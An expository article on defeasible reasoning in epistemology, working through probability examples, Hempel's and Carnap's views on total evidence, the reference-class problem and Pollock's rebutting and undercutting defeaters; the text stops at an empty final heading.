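# How New Evidence Can Make a Rational Belief Unwarranted

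## What it means for a belief to be rational on a body of evidence

In epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and rational belief, a belief is *defeasible* if learning something new could make it unjustified for the person who holds it. This can happen even if what she learns is true and she reasons correctly throughout. Philosophers have discussed such reasoning since Aristotle. Probability theory gives one exact account of it, and logicians and computer scientists have developed others.

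An everyday case shows the pattern. Ruth looks out of her window at seven in the morning, sees that the whole street is wet, and concludes that it rained overnight. Then a neighbour mentions that the street-cleaning truck came through at six, which it seldom does after a wet night. Ruth still believes that the street is wet, and she is right about that, but she should no longer believe that it rained. (The case adapts one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), where the reasoner also recalls that the roofs are dry.)

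### True, probable, rational, known

Ruth's first belief is *true* if it did rain, whatever she saw. It is *probable on the evidence* if the wet street makes rain likely, even if nobody has drawn that conclusion. It is *rational to hold*, or warranted, if it is probable enough on her total evidence (all the evidence she has at the time) and she believes it because of that evidence. She may still not *know* that it rained, since knowledge requires truth and other conditions.

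A rational belief can be false, as Ruth's belief at seven o'clock is if the truck wet the street after a dry night. A true belief can also fail to be rational. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that a man who believes something for a preposterous reason does not believe it rationally, even if it turns out to be true. Even someone who has good evidence for a belief may not hold it rationally. Suppose another neighbour sees the same wet street but bases his belief that it rained on a horoscope. What he has seen makes rain probable, yet he does not hold the belief rationally.

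A belief can also be true and rational without being knowledge. Suppose a light drizzle fell at midnight and dried by two, and the water Ruth sees on the street came from the truck. She then has a true belief on good evidence, but the wet street she relies on has nothing to do with the rain, and few people would say that she knows it rained. Edmund Gettier made cases like this famous in 1963, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* recounts. In this version, the neighbour's remark makes it irrational for Ruth to keep her belief, even though the belief is true.

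### Support relates a proposition to evidence

"No proposition is in itself either probable or improbable," Keynes wrote, just as no place is distant in itself. A village can be three miles from the station and one mile from the church. Likewise, rain can be probable on the evidence available at seven and improbable on the evidence available at five past, without contradiction. Broad (1922) used the same comparison in a review of Keynes's book, pointing out that a proposition can be highly probable on one set of data and highly improbable on another at the same time. If the proposition turns out to be false, that makes no difference to how probable it was on the first set.

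Rain is probable given the wet street alone, but improbable given the wet street and the truck. Both statements were correct before the neighbour spoke and remain correct afterwards. Ruth's total evidence now includes the truck, so the second statement now applies to her instead of the first.

Keynes drew a warning from this about reasoning with the word "probable". If *a* implies *b*, and *a* is true, one can conclude that *b* is true and then forget about *a*. But if *a* only makes *b* probable, one cannot drop *a* from the conclusion, because "*b* is probable" is as incomplete as "*b* is greater than". It also does not follow that *a* and some further fact *c* together make *b* probable. Keynes compared that inference to arguing that because *a* is less than *b*, *a* and *c* together must be less than *b*.

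### Counting the cases

Counting a small number of cases makes the relation between a belief and its evidence exact. Suppose Ruth has a record of 100 mornings and regards today as another of the same sort.

| | Truck came | No truck |
|---|---|---|
| Rain overnight | 1 (street wet) | 35 (street wet) |
| No rain | 4 (street wet) | 60 (street dry) |

Before she looks outside, the probability of rain is 36 in 100, or 0.36. This is her *prior probability*, the one she has before taking in the evidence in question. The *conditional probability* of a hypothesis H given evidence E, written P(H | E), is the share of the E-cases in which H also holds:

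P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is not zero.

It had rained on 36 of the 40 mornings when the street was wet, so P(rain | wet) = 36/40 = 0.9. The truck had come on 5 of those 40 mornings, and it had rained on only one of the 5, so P(rain | wet and truck) = 1/5 = 0.2.

These figures describe how the propositions are related. Under a separate rule, *conditionalization*, someone who learns E and nothing more should set their new probability for H equal to their old P(H | E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into two steps: one sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. When Ruth sees the wet street, the 60 dry mornings drop out and the probability of rain rises to 0.9. When she hears about the truck, the 35 rainy mornings without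 a truck drop out too. That leaves one rainy morning and four without rain, a ratio of 1 to 4 that neither step has changed.

The table contained both the 0.9 and the 0.2 before Ruth got out of bed. Her view of how wet streets and trucks bear on rain never changed. Her confidence went from high to low because she applied that same view to two bodies of evidence, so neither level of confidence need be a mistake.

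Real evidence is often less certain than this. Richard Jeffrey generalized the rule for such cases, and *Conditionalization*, an entry for the *Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, sets out his version. The new probability of H is the average of its probabilities under each possibility, weighted by how likely each possibility now seems. If the neighbour's remark leaves Ruth only 75 percent sure about the truck, her probability for rain still falls from 0.9 to 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4. (The 1 comes from the table, where every wet street without a truck followed rain.)

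Philosophers disagree about where the prior comes from. Keynes held that, given the evidence, logic determines what is probable, independently of anyone's opinion. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the probability axioms and perhaps a few other requirements of coherence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on Bayesian epistemology, seeing a hundred black ravens can then raise one person's probability that the next raven is black and lower another's, without either person being incoherent. For subjective Bayesians, "rational on the evidence" therefore means "rational on the evidence, given a prior". On either view, the reversal occurs whenever a permissible prior makes H probable on E and improbable on E together with the new fact.

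### Conclusions that survive new premises and conclusions that do not

In deductive reasoning, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises also follows from every larger set that contains them. Suppose the crew washes every street on its Tuesday list, and Ruth's street is on the list. It follows that the crew washes her street on Tuesdays, and this still follows if she adds that half the crew has flu or that the forecast is for snow. Logicians call this kind of inference *monotonic*. Inference is *nonmonotonic* if adding a premise can remove a conclusion. For example, "the street is wet" supports "it rained", but "the street is wet and the truck came at six" does not.

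But people do give up conclusions that they reached by deduction. If Ruth finds on Tuesday evening that nobody has washed her street, she will stop believing that the crew washes it on Tuesdays. She must then reject a premise as well, because either the crew skips some streets on its list or hers was never on it. Pollock (2008), in *Defeasible Reasoning*, uses this to distinguish deductive arguments from defeasible ones. One cannot retract the conclusion of a deductive argument without retracting at least one premise, whereas new information can force one to retract a defeasible conclusion while keeping every premise, as when Ruth stops believing that it rained but still believes that the street is wet.

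Ruth withdraws her unconditional belief that it rained, even though P(rain | wet) is still 0.9 in the table. As Keynes pointed out, the conditional probability stays the same because it is relative to the evidence stated in it. The unconditional belief is the one she would act on when deciding whether to water the garden.

### Losing warrant, being careless and forgetting

Ruth's first belief was rational at seven, even though keeping it at five past seven would be irrational. Keynes thought it as absurd to deny that an opinion was probable because objections came to light later as to deny, on reaching a destination, that it was ever three miles away. The two verdicts about Ruth are consistent. She could have settled the night before on a policy of believing in rain if the street is wet, unless the truck has been. Both parts of that policy are sensible at the same time, and the morning's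 events only determine which part applies.

Philosophers disagree about why Ruth must change her probability. Defenders of conditionalization as a rule about change say that her new probabilities should stand in the right relation to her old ones. Time-slice Bayesians, whose position Brian Hedden has developed, hold that what is rational for her at any moment depends only on her total evidence at that moment, not on her earlier opinions as such. In Ruth's case, both views can give the same probability, 0.2.

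Discovering that an earlier belief was careless is different from gaining new evidence that makes a rational belief unwarranted. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old vessel and sends it to sea full of passengers. Clifford argues that the owner would be just as guilty if the ship were sound and made the voyage safely, because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence before him. By the same standard, Ruth's belief was rational because the evidence she had supported it. If the neighbour had told her the previous evening that the truck was coming at six, and she had paid no attention, her total evidence at seven would already have counted against rain, and her belief would have been unwarranted from the start. The difference between the two situations depends on how probable the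 belief was on the evidence the person had at the time, not on whether it turned out to be true or whether she later changed her mind.

People also withdraw conclusions without new evidence, after thinking harder about information they already had. For instance, they may notice that two things they accepted are inconsistent. In that case, the belief may never have been as rational as it seemed.

Forgetting also removes warrant, by taking evidence away rather than adding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology gives the example of Bill, who is certain on the evening of March 15, 1989 that he is having spaghetti for dinner. A year later, he has no idea what he ate. He should no longer be certain that it was spaghetti, though he has learned nothing that counts against it. Conditionalization cannot describe this change. If P(A) = 1, then P(A | B) = 1 for every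 B with a probability above zero, so further learning cannot lower the probability of A.

A stranger case in the same entry involves no forgetting. A traveller to Shangri-La will go by the mountains if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she will go by the sea, and on arrival the guardians will replace her memory of the sea journey with a memory of travelling through the mountains. The coin lands heads, and on the road she is certain that she is in the mountains. When she arrives, her confidence that she came that way should fall to 0.5, because she would have the same memory in either case and so can no longer rely on it.

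*Conditionalization* describes one repair, which is to start from the probabilities a person would have had before learning anything and apply them to all the evidence she has now. This allows her evidence to shrink as well as grow. It also implies that if Ruth forgets about the truck and remembers only the wet street, it becomes rational for her again to believe that it rained.

### From Aristotle to Pollock

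Aristotle distinguished what always holds from what holds "for the most part". His *Nicomachean Ethics* advises anyone who starts from premises of the second kind to be content with conclusions of the same kind. His *Rhetoric* observes that an argument from what usually happens is always open to objection, and that such objections tend to mislead judges in court, because showing that a conclusion is not inevitable does not show that it is not probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* says that Aristotle regarded such reasoning as "merely dialectical" and inferior to scientific proof. That seems too strong, because his *Posterior Analytics* allows demonstration not only from necessary premises but also from premises that hold for the most part, which yield conclusions of the same kind.

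According to the same encyclopedia entry, logicians seem to have studied only deduction from later antiquity well into the twentieth century, and philosophers returned to defeasible reasons only around the middle of that century. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the word "defeasible" into philosophy from property law. In a 1949 lecture to the Aristotelian Society, he applied it to claims such as that a contract exists. An offer, an acceptance and something given in exchange normally make a contract, but fraud or incapacity can defeat the claim even when all of these are present. A judge also has to decide from only the facts that the two parties have put forward, which are incomplete. *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism* (Loui 1995) calls Hart's paper perhaps the first clear statement of the idea. Critics objected strongly to the paper's larger thesis, about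 what it means to ascribe an action to someone, but found defeasibility the most agreeable part.

Roderick Chisholm brought the term into epistemology in 1957. He was trying to explain how sensory experience can justify beliefs about physical objects even though it never guarantees that they are true. He answered that if something looks red to a person, she may presume that it is red, but she may no longer presume this if she learns, say, that all the light in the room is red. Chisholm later described the general structure, now called nonmonotonicity, in which evidence *e* may make *h* evident while *e* together with a further evident proposition *d* does not.

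John Pollock developed the suggestion into a theory, beginning in 1967. In his example, a white wall looks grey in dim light, which makes it reasonable to believe that the wall is grey. He called anything that would make such a conclusion unjustified a *defeater*, and he distinguished defeaters that count against the conclusion from those that undermine its connection with the evidence. On his view, a belief is warranted if some argument from the person's total evidence supports it and ultimately survives all the defeaters that the evidence supplies.

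Pollock dates the revolt against the idea that good reasoning must be deductively valid to the 1960s, although Keynes had rejected that idea in print some forty years earlier. Pollock's short history omits Keynes and starts with Hart. It also includes the artificial intelligence researchers who independently arrived at the philosophers' view in the early 1980s and named it nonmonotonic logic. They wanted a machine to be able to assume that an event leaves most things unchanged, and to drop that assumption when it learned otherwise.

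## How one more piece of evidence can reverse a probability

Ruth's probability for rain fell from 0.9 to 0.2 when she learned one more fact. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel found the same pattern throughout statistical reasoning, and at first it looked to him like a paradox. In *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), he showed that two arguments of the same form, both with true premises, can make opposite conclusions practically certain.

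### Two arguments with true premises and opposite conclusions

Suppose that all sodium salts turn a flame yellow and that a certain crystal is a sodium salt. Then the crystal will turn the flame yellow. If both premises are true, the crystal cannot also belong to a class of things that never turn a flame yellow, so no argument of the same form can have true premises and the opposite conclusion.

Hempel pointed out that this protection disappears once "all" becomes "almost all". Almost all streptococcus infections clear up quickly after penicillin, and John Jones has taken penicillin for his, so he is almost certain to recover quickly. But Jones may also belong to another class of patients, almost none of whom recover quickly. By the same form of argument, he is then almost certain not to recover quickly. Hempel called this the *ambiguity* of statistical explanation and prediction.

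He also gave an example with exact numbers. Urn 1 holds 99 white balls and one black ball, and each of 999 other urns holds 100 black balls. Someone draws one of 1,000 numbered tickets from a bag, then draws a ball from the urn with that number. Only 99 of the 100,000 equally likely combinations of ticket and ball produce a white ball, so the probability of white is 0.00099. If the ticket turns out to be number 1, the ball must come from urn 1, where 99 of the 100 balls are white, so the probability rises to 0.99. The same draw counts both as a draw from the whole arrangement and as a draw from urn 1, and white is far more common among draws from urn 1.

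The case of Jones works in a similar way if some strains of the bacterium resist penicillin. Suppose that a hospital has treated 1,000 patients like him, with these results:

| | Recovered quickly | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant strain | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Other strains | 946 | 14 | 960 |
| All patients | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

If the doctor knows only that Jones has the infection and has taken penicillin, the probability of a quick recovery is 950/1,000 = 0.95. If the laboratory then finds a resistant strain, the probability falls to 4/40 = 0.1. It is still true that Jones took penicillin and that 95 percent of such patients recover quickly.

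### The requirement of total evidence

Keynes's point that probability is relative to evidence resolves part of the puzzle. The two arguments about the ball have different premises, so, as Hempel noted, they do not contradict each other. But both sets of premises are true, and someone who has to bet on the ball's colour still needs to know which to use.

The standard answer is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's *requirement of total evidence*, from *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Anyone who applies probabilities to a real situation must base them on all the evidence available to them. The gambler who has seen ticket 1 should use 0.99, and the doctor who has read the laboratory report should use 0.1. Two opposite conclusions can no longer both be nearly certain, because the probabilities of H and not-H given the same consistent evidence add up to 1.

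One may leave out evidence E₂ if adding it to the rest of the evidence, E₁, does not change the probability of the hypothesis H, that is, if P(H | E₁ and E₂) = P(H | E₁). A physicist who predicts how much of a radon sample will decay in a week can ignore the room's temperature, because it does not affect the rate of decay. Carnap (1955), in *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, gave the example of three people who are about to see the same die thrown. The first knows only that the die is a cube, and for her the probability of an ace is 1/6. The second also knows that the die is loaded, but not which face the load favours, and for him the probability is still 1/6. The third knows that the load favours the ace, so for her the probability is higher. The second person's extra knowledge is irrelevant to the next throw, but it would matter a good deal to what he should expect after a run of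 aces.

Carnap and Hempel regarded the requirement of total evidence as a rule for using inductive logic, not part of the logic itself. Inductive logic covers only how strongly given evidence E supports a given hypothesis H, regardless of who has the evidence. Deductive reasoning is monotonic, meaning that added premises never make a valid argument invalid, so people satisfy the requirement there without trying.

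The requirement also rules out a contrived argument that Hempel used to show how easily rival arguments arise. Take the class made up of Jones and every treated patient who failed to recover quickly. Almost nobody in this class recovers quickly, so by the "almost all" pattern Jones almost certainly won't. But the doctor learns nothing about Jones from his membership, since he would belong to the class whether he recovered or not. On her total evidence, the probability of recovery is still 0.95.

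All this concerns evidence a person already has. The statistician I. J. Good later addressed the separate question of whether the doctor should order the laboratory test at all.

### Suppes's objection

Patrick Suppes, a Bayesian philosopher, thought the requirement of total evidence solved a self-inflicted problem. His example in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* (1966) concerns a man's probability of living at least fifteen more years. This probability is *r* if he is between 50 and 60, and *s* if he is between 55 and 65, where *r* is larger than *s*. The man is 57, so he is in both ranges, and his probability seems to be both *r* and *s*.

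Suppes replied with a rule that any single set of probabilities must obey. If P(A | B) = *r* and P(B) = *p*, then P(A) is at least *rp*. This follows from the theorem on total probability:

P(A) = P(A | B) P(B) + P(A | not-B) P(not-B).

The first term on the right is *rp*, and the second cannot be negative. In the urn case, the probability of white given ticket 1 is 0.99 and the probability of ticket 1 is 0.001. By the rule, the probability of white is therefore at least 0.00099. It is exactly 0.00099 because the other urns contain no white balls.

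When P(B) = 1, the second term is zero and P(A) = *r*. If C is also certain and P(A | C) = *s*, then P(A) = *s*, so *r* = *s*. No coherent person who is certain of both age ranges can therefore have different values for *r* and *s*. The apparent contradiction arises only because the two unequal figures come from the probabilities a person had before learning the man's age, while the conclusion is about her probabilities afterwards. Suppes compared this with the sentences "it rained yesterday" and "it did not rain yesterday", which can both be true if said on different days. Someone who learns B should conditionalize on it, which gives her a new set of probabilities.

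This account correctly explains where the contradiction comes from. It also fits Keynes's warning against dropping the evidence from a probable conclusion. Hempel (1981) restated that warning in *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction* by denying that inductive arguments have a "rule of detachment". Suppes's rule does let a person detach a conclusion, but its second premise is the probability of B within the same set of probabilities, not merely the fact that B is true.

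Suppes went further and claimed that we need no separate requirement of total evidence, because a coherent person's probability for A automatically takes account of everything she thinks relevant. To test this, suppose each of three age bands, 50 to 55, 55 to 60 and 60 to 65, contains 100 men, of whom 90, 70 and 50 respectively will live fifteen more years. Then *r* is 160/200 = 0.8 and *s* is 120/200 = 0.6. For someone who knows that the man is in both ranges, and so between 55 and 60, the right figure is 0.7.

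Suppose she learns both facts but updates only on the first. Her new probability for survival is 0.8, and her new probabilities satisfy every axiom, so she is coherent. Her mistake is to give a probability of only 0.5 to his being over 55, which she knows to be true. Suppes rules this out with an additional axiom, that whatever a person knows or believes to have happened has probability 1 for her. This axiom serves the same purpose as Carnap's requirement. Suppes therefore removes the appearance of contradiction, but a person must still update on everything she has learned.

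Carnap also distinguished probabilities before and after the evidence comes in. *Inductive Logic*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, explains that he began with a measure fixed before any evidence. P(H | E) then gives a person's fair odds for a bet on H, where E is her total relevant evidence at the time.

Suppes was also suspicious of the requirement because people rarely list their evidence when they forecast the weather, climb stairs or catch balls. But the requirement is about which probability is the right one to rely on, and someone can arrive at that probability by habit or skill. Suppes worried more about what should count as evidence. A person senses far more than she can attend to, and a driver who gazes at the scenery for forty seconds is irrational even if he updates perfectly on the scenery. Suppes admitted that this is a further problem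 of total evidence, and that conditional probability does not solve it.

### When the statistics cover only part of what one knows

Under the requirement, the doctor must use the probability given her total evidence. She can read that probability off the hospital table, which has a row for treated patients with a resistant strain. Often, though, nobody has counted the cases that match all of a person's evidence. Coffa (1974), in *Hempel's ambiguity*, discusses Jones, who is both a Texan and a philosopher, assuming that most Texans are millionaires and most philosophers are not.

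We may be unable to infer anything from these two facts about how many Texan philosophers are millionaires. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 Texans are millionaires, that 100 of 1,000 philosophers are, and that 50 people belong to both groups. Those 50 could all be among the 100 millionaire philosophers, or all be among the 100 Texans who are not millionaires, so the figures are consistent with any proportion from 0 to 100 percent. This is an example of the *reference-class problem*, which arises because the probability of a proposition can depend on how one classifies the case, and it may be unclear which classification to use.

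A further statistic can settle which of two conflicting probabilities to use. In an example from Hempel's *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* (1968), 90 percent of people infected with the malaria parasite fall ill, while 95 percent of people with the sickle-cell gene from one parent do not. Jones is infected and carries the gene. If Jones's doctor also knows that 95 percent of infected carriers stay well, she can set the 90 percent figure aside. But more information could reverse the answer again. In his 1962 paper, Hempel imagined a case in two classes, one where an outcome has probability 0.9999 and one where it has probability 0.0001. The probability is 0.9997 among cases in both classes, but 0.00002 among those that also belong to a third class.

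Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies in classes of events, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Hempel adopted a similar rule in 1962 as a rough substitute for the requirement of total evidence, and logicians later turned the preference for more specific information into a rule of inference. Hempel's rule gives no answer for the Texan philosopher, since neither of his two classes contains the other. Hempel also saw that it could give a bad answer. Suppose that 99.99 percent of Fs are G, and that one F also has a feature for which nobody has established a general rate of G. Suppose also that 10,000 other individuals with that feature have been found, and none was G. The narrowest class with a known rate is still F, but it would be foolish to be nearly certain that this individual is G.

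By 1968, Hempel had concluded that his rule demanding the most specific statistics applies to explaining events and cannot replace the total evidence when deciding what to believe. How strongly to believe that Jones will stay well depends on the total evidence. Once Jones has stayed well, that fact is part of the evidence and has probability 1. One can still ask why he stayed well, and the 95 percent figure for infected carriers helps to explain it.

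Narrow classes also pose a practical difficulty because they contain few cases. A doctor who looks for patients with Jones's strain, age, weight and medical history may find three, or none. She has to balance how closely the patients resemble Jones against how many of them there are, and the requirement of total evidence includes no rule for doing so.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that this problem affects not only people who identify probability with frequency, but also versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations, each in its own variant. In Coffa's case, a subjective Bayesian's probability that a Texan philosopher is a millionaire comes from her prior rather than from the statistics, and another coherent person with the same statistics may have a very different probability. *Resolving the reference class problem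 at scale* (2025) argues that when people make a great many predictions at once, statistical tools can make the problem much smaller overall, although these tools cannot solve it for any one individual.

### How strongly the new evidence must count against the belief

When the probabilities are available, Bayes' theorem shows exactly what a reversal takes. The calculation is easiest with *odds*, meaning the probability of H divided by the probability of not-H. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, and a probability of 0.5 to even odds. Let E be the old evidence and D the new item. Then

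P(H | E and D) / P(not-H | E and D) = [P(H | E) / P(not-H | E)] × [P(D | H and E) / P(D | not-H and E)].

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of D if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. The formula comes from the product rule, one of the axioms for conditional probability in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry on *Inductive Logic*. The rule makes P(H and D | E) equal to P(D | H and E) × P(H | E). Dividing this equation by the same equation for not-H gives the odds form.

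For Jones, the old odds on a quick recovery are 19 to 1. A resistant strain turns up in 4 of the 950 patients who recover quickly and in 36 of the 50 who do not, so it is 171 times as common in the second group. Dividing 19 by 171 gives odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 0.1, as in the table. For Ruth, the truck has a likelihood ratio of 1/36, which lowers her odds on rain from 9 to 1 down to 1 to 4.

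A belief held at odds of 19 to 1 falls below even odds only if the new evidence is more than 19 times as probable when the belief is false as when it is true. The evidence can be improbable in both cases. For example, a very rare laboratory finding can overturn a diagnosis if it is much rarer still among patients who have the disease.

### How improbable the new evidence must have been

A reversal also requires evidence that the person had reason to think unlikely. By the product rule again,

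P(not-H | E and D) = P(not-H and D | E) / P(D | E).

The cases in which H is false and D is true are some or all of the cases in which H is false, so P(not-H and D | E) cannot be greater than P(not-H | E). Hence

P(not-H | E and D) ≤ P(not-H | E) / P(D | E).

Suppose that a belief stands at 0.95, so that P(not-H | E) = 0.05. If D brings it down to 0.5, then 0.5 is at most 0.05 / P(D | E), and P(D | E) is at most 0.1. The more confident the belief and the deeper the fall, the less probable D must have been:

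| Probability of H before | Highest possible P(D given E) for a fall to 0.5 | Highest possible P(D given E) for a fall to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.111 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.056 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.011 |

The limit is reached when D is true in every case where H is false. In Hempel's urns, let H be that the ball is black. H starts with a probability of 0.99901, so the probability of white is 0.00099, and every white ball comes from urn 1. Dividing 0.00099 by 0.001, the probability of ticket 1, gives 0.99, which is the probability of white once ticket 1 is known to have been drawn. The limit is also reached in Ruth's case, since the truck came on every wet morning without rain. It is not reached in Jones's case, because 14 patients failed to recover quickly even though their strain was not resistant.

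Improbable evidence is common, and most of it doesn't change a given belief. The licence number of the street-cleaning truck was very improbable in advance, but Ruth learns nothing about rain from it. The bound rules out being confident in a belief while expecting to learn something that would overturn it. It also applies to all the damaging results of a single test taken together. If a laboratory test has twenty possible results that would each lower a probability of 0.95 to 0.5 or less, their combined probability is at most 0.1. A related limit holds over a whole course of learning.

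These limits apply to a person's own probabilities, and actual frequencies may fall outside them. If the hospital's records come from a decade when resistance was rare, resistant strains may now turn up in far more than 4 percent of patients, and the doctor will have to revise her forecasts more often than she expected.

### Two items that each support a belief and together oppose it

A reversal can also come from an item that would have supported the belief if it had come alone. Salmon, in *Confirmation and Relevance* (1975), follows Carnap in separating two senses in which evidence can support, or "confirm", a hypothesis. It can make the hypothesis highly probable, or it can make it more probable than it was before. A hypothesis that rises from 0.1 to 0.3 has gained support in the second sense but is still improbable. One that stays at 0.95 has gained no support in that sense but is still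 highly probable.

In the second sense, two items can each support H and jointly oppose it. Take 100 equally likely cases, divided as follows:

| | H true | H false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ only | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| E₂ only | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Both | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Neither | 9 | 31 | 40 |

H is true in 50 of the 100 cases, so its initial probability is 0.5. E₁ is true in 35 cases, and H is true in 21 of those, so learning E₁ alone raises the probability to 0.6. The figures for E₂ are the same. But H is true in only 1 of the 10 cases with both, so someone who learns both should assign H a probability of 0.1. For example, H might be that a patient will feel better by morning, E₁ that she has taken one medicine, and E₂ that she has taken another. Each medicine helps most people who take it alone, but the two interact badly.

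E₂ therefore raises the probability of H by 0.1 for someone who knows nothing else, and lowers it by 0.5 for someone who already knows E₁. Salmon's definition of relevance allows for this because it defines relevance as the change a piece of evidence makes to a probability, given a stated background. Whether E₂ is evidence for H depends on what else the person knows.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of E₁ and E₂ gives the correct ratio for the pair only if the two are independent of each other both when H is true and when it is false. Here they are not. They occur together in 1 of the 50 cases where H is true and in 9 of the 50 where it is false, so the correct ratio for the pair is 1/9. E₁ is true in 21 of the 50 cases where H is true and in 14 of the 50 where it is false, a ratio of 1.5, and the ratio for E₂ is also 1.5. Multiplying these ratios would give odds of 2.25 to 1 in favor of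 H, or a probability of about 0.69. A nurse who knew how well each medicine works alone, and assumed that their effects were independent, would therefore expect the patient to feel better by morning, when the odds are 9 to 1 against it.

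## Evidence against a conclusion and evidence against its support

The neighbour's remark about the street-cleaning truck counts against Ruth's belief in two ways. The truck explains the water on the street, so the water is no longer evidence of rain. The truck also seldom comes after a wet night, so its visit is itself some evidence that the night was dry. The first effect alone would have returned her probability for rain to 0.36, where it stood before she looked outside. The second lowers it further, to 0.2. Pollock built his theory of defeasible reasoning on the difference between these two effects, which often occur separately.

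### Pollock's definitions

Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, distinguishes conclusive reasons, which entail their conclusions, from *prima facie* reasons, which only create a presumption in favour of their conclusions that a defeater can remove. An open shop door, for instance, gives a passer-by a prima facie reason to think the shop is open for business.

Pollock stated the theory more exactly in a 1999 book with Joseph Cruz, which McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, quotes. Their definitions treat reasons and defeaters as mental states, such as beliefs and experiences:

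- A state M is a *reason* for a person to believe Q if and only if it is logically possible for her to become justified in believing Q on the basis of being in M.
- If M is a reason to believe Q, another state M* is a *defeater* for it if and only if M and M* combined are not a reason to believe Q.
- A *rebutting* defeater is a defeater that is also a reason to believe that Q is false.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a defeater that is also a reason to doubt or deny a certain link between M and Q. If M is the belief that P, the link is that P would not be true unless Q were true. If M is an experience, the link is that the person would not be having it unless Q were true.

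McGrath simplifies the last two definitions. Pollock and Cruz seem to think that a reason to deny Q, or to deny the link, is what makes something a defeater. If so, the definitions need not also require it to pass the general test for defeaters, because it will pass automatically. The main dispute became whether it always passes.

### Two ways to lose a poll's support

Sturgeon's *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* illustrates the theory with a pollster who surveys 1,000 Texas voters at random. She finds that 87 percent say they will vote Republican, and concludes that roughly 87 percent of Texans will do so. Then she learns that the respondents decided their answers by flipping coins. (The coins would have to be weighted, since fair ones would almost never produce 870 Republican answers.) She still believes that 87 percent gave that answer, and the coin flips are no reason to think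 that her conclusion is false. But they undercut her reason for it, because she can no longer think that so many people would have given that answer only if about that share of Texans were going to vote Republican.

Suppose instead that a rival firm polls another 1,000 Texans at random, and only 40 percent say they will vote Republican. This result is a reason to believe the first pollster's conclusion is false, so it is a rebutting defeater. It contains no information about how her respondents chose their answers.

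The coin flips leave the pollster with only the evidence she had apart from the poll. She should suspend judgment if that evidence is neutral and follow it otherwise. For example, if no party had ever won more than 60 percent of the vote in Texas, she should go back to thinking that an 87 percent share is very unlikely. Her reason would be the past elections, since the coin flips are not evidence about how Texans will vote.

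If the rival poll is much better than her own, she may reverse her opinion and believe that the Republican share is near 40 percent. An undercutting defeater, however strong, cannot justify this reversal by itself. If the two polls are equally good and she has no other evidence, she should believe neither result. Pollock compares this to hearing one reliable friend say it is raining outside and another say it is sunny.

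Some researchers in artificial intelligence have defended "credulous" reasoners, which pick one of two equally supported conclusions at random, arguing that doing something is often better than doing nothing. Pollock replies that this confuses deciding what to believe with deciding what to do. Someone who cannot tell which of two picnic sites is better can pick one at random. But a doctor who cannot tell which of two diseases a patient has may do better to wait, if both are mild without treatment and the wrong treatment would do serious harm. A doctor who had already settled on a diagnosis at random could not take the difference between these cases into account.

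A rebutting defeater can also undercut. With random samples of this size, chance produces errors of only about two or three percentage points, so it cannot explain a gap of 47 points between the polls. At least one poll must have some other source of error. Moretti and Piazza report in *Defeaters in current epistemology* that James Pryor has made the same point in general form. Someone who accepts the stronger evidence against a conclusion has to explain why her original evidence supported it, and the best explanation may be that the original evidence was unreliable in this case.

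### Partial defeat and reinstatement

New evidence can also weaken a reason without removing it. *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent* (2016) calls defeat *categorical* if it makes a justified belief unjustified, and *graded* if it leaves the belief less justified but still justified.

Suppose the pollster learns that only 100 of her 1,000 respondents flipped coins, but not which ones. If all 100 answered "Republican", then 770 of the other 900 did too, or 86 percent. If none of the 100 did, then 870 of the other 900 did, or 97 percent. Her poll now gives a less precise estimate of the Republican share, but it still strongly supports the conclusion that most Texans will vote Republican. By Pollock's definition, the new information is not a defeater for that weaker conclusion, because the poll and the new information together are still a reason to believe it. The definition covers only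 complete defeat, and a full theory also needs a way to measure how strong a reason is.

A defeated reason can regain its force through *reinstatement*, when something defeats its defeater. In Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, someone who has seen many swans, all white, concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, which rebuts the conclusion. Then Simon, whom the person regards as very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon offers no information about swans, and Herbert could still be right by accident. But the person no longer has any reason to believe Herbert, so the original observations support the conclusion again. Larger networks of conflicting arguments need a systematic rule for deciding which arguments to accept, and logicians have proposed several.

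Similarly, if the colleague who told the pollster about the coin flips turns out to have confused her survey with another one, the pollster can rely on her poll again. A third, sound poll that also found 87 percent would let her draw the same conclusion again, but it would not restore the first poll as evidence. She would then believe both that roughly 87 percent of Texans will vote Republican and that her own respondents' answers were unrelated to that fact. As Sturgeon notes, these beliefs are consistent. An undercutting defeater is therefore compatible with the conclusion it leads a person to give up.

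### Defeaters that supply a new reason

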